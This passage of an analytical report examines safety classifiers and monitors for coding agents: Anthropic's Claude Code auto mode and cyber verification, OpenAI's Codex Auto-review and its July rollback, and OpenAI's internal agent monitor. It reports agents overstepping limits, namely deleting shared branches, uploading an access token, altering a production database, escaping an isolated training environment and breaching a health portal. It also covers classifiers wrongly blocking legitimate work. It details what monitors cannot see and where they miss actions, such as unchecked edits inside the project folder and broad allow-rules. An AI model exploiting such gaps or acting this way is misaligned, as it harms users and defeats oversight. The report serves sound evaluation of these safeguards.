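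Anthropic also offers verification as a remedy for professionals. Under its earlier rules, described in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, users could not get blocks lifted by applying if the activity had almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware. In October 2026 the company replaced a single level of access with three. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) names them Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and they cover Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access and need a paid plan. Organisations apply once for all their staff, and Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days.

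The company also lists work that anyone may do without approval, including reviewing code for security, looking for vulnerabilities in one's own source code and sorting security alerts. This partly answers the objection to verification, since most developers never need to do more. Analysing malware or testing whether an exploit works may still trigger a block. However, the list helps users only when the classifier applies it correctly, and recognising whether code is the user's own is as hard for Anthropic as for OpenAI.

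Anthropic can turn down an honest applicant because it considers whether it can confirm who the organisation is, which country's laws apply to it, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, it reviews every organisation with the American government. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, which a security firm with confidential clients may be unable to accept.

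Anthropic warns approved members that permitted work may still be refused or blocked while it refines the safeguards. In the autumn, the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reported complaints that Opus 5.5 was blocking reverse engineering, the analysis of a finished program to learn how it works. Defenders use reverse engineering to study malware, and others use it to copy commercial software, so blocking it will stop some of both.

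## Claude Code auto mode and the blocking of single agent actions

The safeguards on Opus 4.7 judge what a user asks for, but an agent can take a harmful action while carrying out a harmless request. A developer who tells Claude Code to tidy up a project expects it to delete something, but it might delete the wrong thing. Claude Code used to guard against this by asking the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In *auto mode*, a classifier decides instead. If it blocks an action, the agent keeps working and looks for another way, so a false positive usually disrupts the user's work far less than a suspended account or an afternoon with a weaker model.

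Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, describes incidents from the company's log. Claude deleted branches (parallel versions of a program's code) from a shared repository after misreading an instruction. It also uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a production database (one in live use). Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the model was trying to help but went further than the user wanted. Auto mode is also meant to stop agents that follow a prompt injection or pursue their own goals, but Anthropic tuned the classifier to overeager actions and honest mistakes.

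### From proposal to decision

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test and push the result to the team's shared repository. Claude first reads some files. Auto mode allows reading and searching without a check because they can't change anything. Claude then edits the faulty file. Auto mode also allows edits inside the project folder without a check, because checking them would slow down routine coding and the developer can undo them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.

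Claude needs a shell command to run the test, and the developer's rules are applied to that command first. A rule that forbids a particular command, or requires a prompt for it, always applies. A narrow rule that permits one command, such as `npm test`, lets that command skip the classifier. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would allow almost anything. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that even a narrow rule can admit a destructive option that the rule's author didn't foresee. Users can choose a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay.

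The push goes to the classifier because the developer has no rule for it. The classifier also handles web requests, calls to external tools, changes outside the project folder and the launch of helper agents. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, first gives a single yes or no. If it finds no problem, the push goes ahead. If it flags the push, the same model processes the same text again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding.

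The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. Removing the tool output keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file. A separate probe scans that output and warns the agent about suspicious passages. When Anthropic also withheld the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

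An explicit instruction can lift most blocks. For example, the instruction "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but a general request to clean up the repository doesn't. Even an explicit instruction can't lift the absolute prohibitions, which by default cover sending data outside the trusted environment.

By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the repositories connected to it. It therefore treats a push to another of the company's repositories as a possible leak until someone lists that repository as trusted. Anthropic names pushes to a company's own repositories among the most common false positives. Older versions of Claude Code allowed pushes only to certain branches of the current repository, but newer ones allow them to any branch unless its name suggests that a push would publish or deploy the code.

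### What the slower check adds

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked about 850 of the 10,000 calls. The slower check cleared about 810 of them and left 40 blocked. It also released about 11% of the dangerous, overeager actions that the filter had caught.

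The slower check helps even though a second reading by the same model usually adds little, because many of the filter's mistakes come from how Anthropic deliberately set it up. The filter was told to block too much and given no room to reason, whereas the slower check can reason and isn't told to over-block. The slower check can't correct errors caused by missing information. If neither check has information showing that a storage bucket belongs to the user's employer, both will treat an upload to it as a leak.

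Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. In one case, it treated a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed change that colleagues review) as consent to force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned.

The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The false-positive rate is based on a larger sample, but all the calls came from Anthropic's staff, whose projects may suit the classifier better than a hospital's or a bank's.

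Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks could be wrong. If one checked call in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented rate), auto mode would stop about eight dangerous calls and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000. Blocking would still reduce total harm as long as a dangerous action did more than about five times the harm of a wrongful block. Deleting a production database does far more harm than that if a wrongful block only causes the agent a few seconds of extra work.

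### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the denial instead of the action's result, along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. According to Anthropic, a false positive therefore leads to a single retry, after which Claude usually finds another path.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user for input. These limits guard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, and they bring in a person when the classifier keeps blocking legitimate work. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, as in an automated nightly job, it can't ask anyone, so it ends the process. A run of false positives then causes the most disruptive kind of halt, because the job may be left half done.

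How often this happens depends on whether the errors come singly or in groups. If they were independent, a session with 200 checked calls would have a chance of

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

of at least one wrongful block. Three in a row would occur by chance in only about one such session in 80,000, so false positives would almost never trigger the limit.

The errors are probably not independent. A classifier that doesn't recognise a company's package server will block the first download from it and probably the next ones too. Retries add to this because the agent's new attempt often resembles the old one. If wrongful blocks always came in groups of four, at the same average rate of 0.4%, the 200-call session would have only about an 18% chance of containing any, but a user who had one would often reach the limit of three straight away.

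*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes how several firms use auto mode. At Gusto, a software company, roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included a denial, which the article presents as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But the figure doesn't separate right denials from wrong ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked calls each would include a denial even if none of the actions were dangerous. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, said that the classifier's interventions had made sense to him and came with explanations.

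In most sessions with recent versions, users no longer get such an explanation. They see only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the classifier now outputs a severity score instead of a written reason. The user has to open the conversation, find the blocked call and work out why it was blocked.

Users can remedy a block within minutes, faster than through an appeal and without involving Anthropic's staff. They can open a list of recent denials and mark one for retry, or state in their next message that they want the action. For a recurring block, they can list the destination as trusted or write an exception in ordinary language. Claude Code can also draft a list of trusted destinations from the project's files and recent commands. These remedies leave the decision to someone who knows whether a server belongs to the company.

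An exception written by a developer can override one of the organisation's ordinary block rules. An organisation that wants a limit developers can't override has to use an absolute prohibition or a rule that applies before the classifier.

The list of denials also omits some harmless actions that auto mode stopped. If the classifier fails to reach a verdict, for instance because its answer is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action but doesn't add it to the list. The classifier hasn't labelled the action harmful, so the block isn't strictly a false positive, but the user loses just as much time.

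### How well people review permission prompts

Anthropic's case for auto mode rests on a comparison with human approval. In March, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate had reached 97% by August. Most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, which suggests that they do read what they are shown when the question seems worth their time.

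Many users had stopped answering permission prompts. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to approve shell commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any code run.

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

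| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier caught 937, or 89%. A person reviewing every command alongside the classifier would have added only six catches. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline is the best evidence here for approval fatigue. The earlier laboratory experiment with intrusion alarms found no significant decline of this kind, but it compared groups with different shares of false alarms, not the beginning and end of a long session.

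Anthropic designed the study and sells the product that performed better. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. They also knew the project less well than its owner would. These conditions could exaggerate the gap, but it is so large that they may not explain all of it.

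The study did not measure wrongful blocks. It measured how many dangerous commands each side missed, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's other tests for the August launch have the same gap. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's repository. Better information could also reduce wrongful blocks, but Anthropic reported only the effect on misses. In another commissioned test, by Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against a GPT model in Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart for its Codex agent. Even without auto mode, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier could add little protection.

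Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose the mode, and some use manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck reports that Kunsman, the Gusto engineer who found the classifier's interventions sensible, leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. Manual sessions may therefore contain more serious harm because more of them involve systems where it is possible.

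### An independent test with ambiguous tasks

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, report far worse results in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests that make the user's aim clear but not its limits. In April 2026 they ran the requests through auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and judged each of the agent's 253 attempts to change something. Auto mode blocked 19.8% of the harmless actions and allowed 81% of the harmful ones, defined as actions on anything outside what the user had authorised.

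The requests concern four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services and removing stored files. The researchers varied how precisely the user names the target, how many targets the request could cover, and whether the work affects a test or production system. In one example, the user asks Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The right target is job-dev-4812-a, and Claude must leave the similarly named job-dev-4812-s alone. A fixed rule based on the ticket, the owner and the system determines the correct answer for each request.

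Such tasks are hard for this classifier because Anthropic removed the results of the agent's queries from its view. The agent can look up who owns each job on the cluster, but the classifier has to guess whether a request about ticket 4812 matches a command with a job's name. A wrong guess can block the cancellation of the right job or allow the cancellation of someone else's. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on the scale of an action, since it tended to stop commands with many targets and allow precise but unauthorised ones, though they caution that the mix of tasks explains part of that pattern.

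The classifier never saw 93 of the 253 actions at all, because they were edits to files inside the project folder.

| | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits without a check | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

The test environment recorded its jobs, services and stored objects in files within the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing an object, it often edited the record directly. Auto mode allowed these edits automatically, as it allows any change to the project's code. Of the 78 harmful actions that got through in the tasks about stored files, 49 were such edits. In many real projects, changing a local file wouldn't delete anything from a cloud service, but the loophole is realistic for teams that control their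 servers through configuration files, because an edit can later take effect on live systems.

The unchecked edits raise the miss rate but lower the false-positive rate, because the 42 harmless ones count as correctly allowed. Among the actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones. It blocked the other 29.7%, but it also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions, so overall a blocked action was no more likely to be harmful than an allowed one.

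Results varied by type of task. For job cancellations, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 harmful actions and only 6 of 57 harmless ones. Of the 22 wrongful blocks, 13 came from service restarts, where auto mode stopped many authorised commands on production systems. The agent then retried blocked commands one by one, and each further block counted as another false positive. But auto mode also helped most with restarts. The agent safely completed 19 of the 32 restart tasks with it, compared with 14 without any permission checks. Across all 128 tasks, the number rose only from 38 to 42, a difference that could be due to chance because each task was run only once.

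Some of the 22 may also reflect a disagreement about what the user had authorised. Under the benchmark's rule, a remark that a stale job "could use attention" permits the agent to cancel it. Anthropic tells its classifier to treat vague requests as insufficient authorisation, and its examples of correct blocks include stopping an agent that picks a job to cancel because its name is similar. The same block can therefore be a false positive by the researchers' standard and correct by Anthropic's.

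The study is also limited to one agent model, invented maintenance tasks, and a version of the classifier that Anthropic has since given more information. A language model judged the actions, although a person who checked 50 of them agreed with it on 44. More than half of the actions (142 of 253) were harmful, so the share of blocks that were justified cannot be used to estimate the share in normal use.

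Ji and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the workloads differ. As a rough example, if only one checked call in 100 resembled those in AmPermBench, and auto mode wrongly blocked 32% of these, those blocks alone would produce an overall false-positive rate of 0.32%, most of Anthropic's 0.4%. A web designer might then rarely meet a wrongful block, while an engineer who frequently restarts production services would meet them often. OpenAI's cyber classifiers affect users unevenly in much the same way.

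Ji and colleagues suggest that in production systems, auto mode could ask for confirmation instead of refusing outright. Users can already set a rule that always prompts for confirmation of chosen commands. A few prompts in a session would also be less likely to make a reviewer inattentive than a prompt for every command.

### The rollout of auto mode

Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview for its Team plan, and on 14 August 2026 made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It stayed opt-in for business customers on Enterprise plans or the API while their administrators reviewed the change. Since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Settings stored in a repository can't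 switch it on, so nobody can share a project that quietly removes another developer's prompts.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team customers. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. Administrators can turn auto mode off in Claude Code, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

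The company notes that its published test data apply only to Claude Code. The false-positive rate of 0.4% comes from programmers' tool calls, but the other apps also serve people who don't program. An office worker whose agent can't send a report may find it harder than a developer to tell whether the classifier prevented a leak or misread the address.

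## Codex Auto-review and its rollback in July 2026

Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode, checks far fewer actions. OpenAI released it in April 2026 for Codex, which runs commands in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment. By default, Codex can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local programs there, but it can't use the network. No reviewer checks actions within those limits. To go beyond them, Codex must send a request, which a separate agent approves or denies. In July, OpenAI reversed a change to this reviewer, reportedly after it had blocked ordinary work for four days.

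### Review at the edge of the sandbox

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer handles commands that need more permissions than the sandbox grants, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites, and calls to outside tools that require approval. If a developer asks Codex to fix a test and push the result, nobody reviews the edit or the test run, but Codex has to request approval for the push because it needs network access.

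The reviewer receives the request with a shortened record of the session, which typically includes the user's messages, Codex's visible comments, and relevant tool calls with their output. OpenAI withholds only Codex's private reasoning, whereas auto mode's classifier receives neither the agent's comments nor the tool output. OpenAI's reviewer can therefore use the output of an earlier query to confirm that a computing job belongs to the user, while auto mode's classifier has to guess. This should prevent some wrongful denials, but it also exposes the reviewer to any instructions an attacker has planted in the tool output. The reviewer can run read-only checks to get missing information, though it rarely does.

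When the reviewer denies an action, it gives Codex a reason. Codex must then find a materially safer way to proceed or ask the user, and must not seek the same result through a workaround. A turn, which is Codex's work on one user message, ends after three denials in a row or ten in its last 50 reviews. A review that times out doesn't count as a denial, and Codex is told that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe.

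The sandbox keeps the number of reviews low, but it also means that some harmful actions don't reach the reviewer. Codex doesn't send edits inside the project folder for review, and Ji and colleagues found the same gap in auto mode.

### OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times. Auto-review reduced this to three, a factor of 240, which OpenAI describes as "roughly 200x".

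OpenAI warns that these ratios depend on the environment and the sandbox settings, and its own environment is unusual. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that lets employees' agents reach expected destinations, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A firm without a list of expected destinations would send many more routine connections to the reviewer.

The reviewer's instructions may also differ between OpenAI and its customers. *Use workspace requirements for guardian prompt override (#14727)*, a description of a Codex code change, explains how to give OpenAI's own workspace a prompt with company-specific additions. If OpenAI was using that prompt when it collected its figures, the figures come from a slightly different reviewer than the one its customers get.

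### Why 99.1% approval is not a false-positive rate

OpenAI reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of employees' sessions from March 2026. The remaining 0.9% would be the false-positive rate only if every request in the sample was harmless, and nobody has published a check of the denied ones.

The sample consisted of requests that users had approved. Their approval is weak evidence that an action was harmless, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. Some of the denials may therefore have caught a user's mistake. With h for the share of harmful requests in the sample, T for the detection rate and F for the false-positive rate,

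0.9% = h × T + (1 − h) × F

Trębacz and colleagues measured a detection rate of 90.3% on synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. If the reviewer detected real cases at the same rate, the same approval rate would be consistent with very different results.

| Harmful requests among those users approved | False-positive rate | Share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.45% | 50% |
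| 0.9% | 0.09% | 10% |

As long as harmful requests are rare, the approval rate implies a false-positive rate of at most about 0.9% for requests like these. It gives almost no information about precision.

OpenAI also gives an "effective approval rate" of 99.93%, which counts every action inside the sandbox as approved. This figure shows how rarely the reviewer stops Codex. The remaining 0.07% is not comparable to Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%, because most of the actions in OpenAI's denominator were never reviewed.

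The other published results measure how often Auto-review missed dangerous actions. It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When destructive deletions and data tampering were included, the rate fell to 90.2%. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. People labelling real denials would also disagree about what counts as harmful.

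Labelling the denials would still be feasible because there are so few. At the rates in the snapshot, a million actions would produce 72,000 reviews and 700 denials. At ten minutes each, people who knew the projects could judge all 700 in about 117 hours. If they found 350 wrong, precision would be 50%. The false-positive rate could also be estimated without reading the approvals. Since nearly all reviewed requests are presumably harmless, it would be close to 350 / 72,000, or 0.49%.

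### What OpenAI tracks in production

Trębacz and colleagues list the signals that OpenAI monitors to see how much Auto-review interferes with users' work. Some of these signals are much more useful than others for finding errors.

| Signal | What it reveals about wrongful denials |
|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Nothing directly, only how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox |
| Approval and rejection rates | A sudden change, but not its cause |
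| Added delay | Nothing, since right and wrong decisions both take time |
| User overrides | Individual denials that a user disagreed with |
| Frequently flagged commands | Groups of similar denials that someone can check together |

A user override is the closest thing to a judgment of whether a single denial was correct. The `/approve` command lists up to ten recent denials, and the user can select one to retry. The approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and is told that the user approved it, but it can deny the action again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

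Overrides probably undercount the errors. In the snapshot, Codex continued without the user's help after four of the seven denials, so the user had little reason to open the list, even if Codex's original plan had been harmless and better. A hurried user can also override a correct denial. OpenAI could correct for both problems by asking users about a random sample of denials, including those after which Codex found another way.

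Rejection rates are hard to interpret when other parts of the program change at the same time. *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a new setting that lets outside tools read data freely but requires approval before they change it. If many users switched to this setting, the reviewer would receive a different mix of requests, and its rejection rate could change even if it still decided each kind of request the same way.

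### What is known about the July regression

OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of the Codex command-line program on Thursday 9 July 2026, and version 0.144.2 the following Monday. Vaughan, in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, writes that version 0.144.0 contained a new prompt for the reviewer, which Codex's code calls Guardian. He claims that the reviewer then classified ordinary `git push` commands to private repositories as data theft, publishing a software package as a supply-chain attack, and routine replacement of credentials as an attempt to steal them.

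OpenAI gave a much shorter account in its release note for 0.144.2. As Vaughan quotes it, the company "Restored the previous Guardian auto-review policy, request format, and tool behavior" after a "prompting regression". A regression is a change that makes software worse, so OpenAI admits that something went wrong with the reviewer. The quoted note doesn't identify the version that introduced the fault. It also doesn't mention pushes or false positives, and "regression" could also describe a reviewer that had become too lenient.

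Vaughan cites the 0.144.0 release notes for the blocked pushes, but notes published with a release could hardly report a fault that users discovered afterwards. In his own guide to that version, written the day it came out, he promises to cover every change relevant to practitioners but doesn't mention a new reviewer prompt. The summary by the release tracker Tech Dev Notes, *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026), doesn't mention one either. Vaughan gives no source for the claims about packages and credentials.

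Vaughan also lists complaints from Codex's issue tracker. Judging by their titles, these concern OpenAI's separate cyber-misuse classifiers, including one from 11 July, when the faulty prompt was supposedly in use. He treats the two systems as parts of one crisis, although a fix to Auto-review would not have helped those users. His blog isn't always careful with details, either. Its release guide gives a command for updating Codex that names Anthropic's software package instead of OpenAI's.

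The story about pushes is still plausible. A push sends private code to another computer, and OpenAI tells the reviewer to block transfers of private data to untrusted destinations. The decision therefore depends on whether the reviewer classifies the repository as trusted, and a small change in wording or in the information it receives could switch almost every push from approved to denied. Auto mode often makes the same mistake.

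If it happened as Vaughan describes, Codex would have recovered from a denial less often than usual. An agent that can't download a file from one site may find it elsewhere, but it seldom has a safer way to push code to a particular repository. Codex would have had to ask the user, or keep requesting approval until the third denial ended the turn.

### Testing, releasing and reversing a change

Testing a new policy on past harmless traffic is the easiest protection against this kind of error. OpenAI already had a suitable sample in the requests its employees approved in March. It could run the old and new policies on the same requests and have people read only those where the decisions differ. OpenAI hasn't said whether it did this before the July change.

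Vaughan argues that no set of tests can guarantee that a new prompt is better in every respect. That is true, but a fault as crude as blocking every push doesn't require a guarantee. If pushes made up 5% of reviewed requests (an invented share), a random sample of just 60 would contain at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

For a kind of request that occurs once in 1,000 requests, the sample would need about 3,000 cases. Old traffic also can't contain requests from tools that didn't exist yet, so replaying it will miss some errors.

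A replay has to reproduce the whole review. The July rollback restored the request format and tool behaviour along with the policy, which suggests that OpenAI had changed more than the wording of the prompt. If a new format left out the owner of a repository, for example, testing the new policy on requests in the old format would not reveal the problem. Changing one part at a time would also make it easier to find the cause. OpenAI's employees are imperfect testers if their workspace still uses its own prompt, because their reviews would differ from those other users receive.

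The test needs a limit on how many additional false alarms OpenAI will accept for better detection. In a post about its code-review agent, OpenAI said it had accepted a modest loss of detection to keep the agent's warnings reliable, because users bypass tools that raise too many false alarms. The same reasoning applies to Auto-review, whose users can switch to Full Access and lose both the review and the sandbox's protection.

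Gradual release can catch problems that the replay misses. Tech Dev Notes dates the last test version to 08:16 UTC on 9 July (*Codex CLI 0.144.0-alpha.4*, 2026) and the stable version to 18:16 UTC, ten hours later. The reviewer change may already have been in earlier test versions, but ten hours is little time for the few people who install them to find and report a problem.

A small group of ordinary users would have been enough to reveal the blocked pushes, provided OpenAI looked at the share of reviews that ended in denial or at the most frequently flagged commands. Suppose again that pushes make up 5% of reviews and that the new policy denies all of them. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, denials would rise from 7 to about 43, but the effective approval rate would fall only from 99.93% to 99.57%, which looks harmless. Among the first 200 reviews, however, there would be about 12 denials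 instead of the usual two, and `git push` would top the list of frequently flagged commands.

OpenAI rolled the policy back fairly quickly, in four days including a weekend, according to Vaughan's dates. But OpenAI publishes the default policy as part of Codex's code, so a user who had installed the faulty version probably kept it until the next update. If OpenAI could switch the policy back from its own servers, it could undo a mistake for everyone at once. OpenAI also advises firms that customise the policy to start by copying the default wording. A firm that did so during those four days may have kept the fault after the rollback.

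OpenAI has continued to change the system. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) reports that on 7 August it added a flag, `--approve-for-me`, which hands approval decisions to Auto-review without a change to the settings file. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists further changes to the reviewer in version 0.170.0 of 18 November, including one that reserves space in the reviewer's input for certain command results. Such changes can shift the reviewer's decisions even when the policy stays the same, so they need the same tests as a new prompt.

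A rollback doesn't remove workarounds users adopted before it. Someone whose pushes kept failing could have written a rule that lets Codex run every `git push` outside the sandbox without review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had already allowed all commands beginning with `python`. If the user forgot to delete the push rule after 13 July, Auto-review would still not check any push, including one that sent the company's code to an attacker's repository.

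## Human review of alerts from OpenAI's monitor of its internal agents

OpenAI runs a second monitor on the coding agents its employees use, so that someone can still find actions that went through without review. The trade site IT Brief UK, which described the system in March 2026, said these agents are a sensitive case because they can reach some of the company's systems and read the documentation and code behind its safeguards.

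### From a finished session to a reviewer

The monitor, built on the model GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads a session within 30 minutes of the session ending. It looks for behaviour that doesn't fit what the user wanted or that breaks the company's security rules. It then assigns the session a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. These reviewers see only what the monitor passes on, whereas in a security operations centre with tiers, a person takes each new alert.

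The monitor also reads the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from Auto-review. Access to this reasoning can prevent some false alarms. For example, an agent that opens a file of passwords may be looking for the one the user mentioned or collecting them all. The tool call looks the same in both cases, but the reasoning may show what the agent is doing.

A severity level describes how bad the behaviour would be, not how likely the monitor is to have classified the session correctly. Reviewers need to know both, because a 5% chance of a stolen password calls for a different response from a 95% chance of an untidy file.

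### What a thousand alerts imply

The news article *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents* reports OpenAI's own figures. Over about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, high-stakes cases such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims.

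If "tens of millions" means 20 million, one session in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. The false-positive rate at that level was therefore at most about 0.005%, even if every alert was wrong. Reviewers received about seven alerts a day, which would take a little over an hour to review at ten minutes each. By contrast, *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of detectors for agents that cheat on programming tasks, compares its detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%. On 20 million sessions, that rate would produce 200,000 false alarms, or about 1,300 a day.

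The low rate does not measure precision, and the deliberate tests make precision harder to define. When a tester stages misbehaviour, the monitor describes it correctly, but nobody is in danger. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 alerts came from tests, 100 from real misbehaviour and 300 from mistakes. Precision would be 70% if OpenAI counted the tests as successes, but only 25% if it left them out. The second figure is the relevant one for an employee whose ordinary session the monitor has flagged.

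The mistakes may come mostly from one kind of work, as with OpenAI's cyber classifiers. If all 300 mistakes came from 3,000 sessions in which engineers repaired login systems, the false-positive rate for that work would be 10%. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), another study of monitors for cheating agents, therefore counts false alarms separately for agents that failed honestly and those that succeeded honestly. An agent that fails a task and reports it badly can look much more like a cheat than one that succeeds.

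At the highest level, zero alerts means zero false alarms. But a monitor that couldn't recognise scheming at all would have the same record.

The reported counts also leave out the number of low-severity flags, the share of wrong alerts at each level, and how often two reviewers agree about the same session. If the monitor gave 1% of sessions a low-severity flag, there would be 200,000 flagged sessions, far too many for people to read. These flags do little harm to users, but a serious case graded too low would be lost among them. OpenAI found errors of this kind in September 2026, after agents had reached outside services from a training environment meant to be isolated. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring had not given all of these cases the expected severity. Some alerts were also misread, because an agent's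 failure to find the information it wanted was taken as a sign that it had not got out of the environment.

A blind audit, like the one Anthropic could run on its bans, would provide the missing figures on precision and agreement. For *HACKTRACE*, an annotator who was not an author labelled 305 sessions blind. The sample covered every category that the automatic judge used, plus 30 sessions that a fixed rule had labelled harmless. OpenAI could do the same with a few hundred sessions from each severity level. Precision might be modest. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI auditors raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. This figure is second-hand and would depend heavily on the share of misbehaving agents in the study's test cases.

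### Employee reports as a yardstick

OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor works is a comparison with incidents reported by employees. The monitor reportedly flagged all of these incidents and found others that employees had not reported. The strength of this evidence depends first on the number of employee reports, which the news article doesn't give. If there were 20 and the monitor caught them all, it could still miss up to 14% of similar incidents, at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten reports, the limit would be 26%.

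Employees notice a deleted folder or a strange message, but an agent that reads a file it shouldn't may leave no visible trace in their work. Collecting more reports from employees would not remove this bias. The monitor probably also finds conspicuous cases easiest, so its agreement with employees is weak evidence about the cases both miss. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate.

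In a later case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June 2026 while looking for information about public spending on medicines. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, according to Mediafax. The agent may have been outside the coding monitor's coverage, so the case doesn't contradict the claim about employee reports, but it shows that a list of what people reported at the time can be incomplete.

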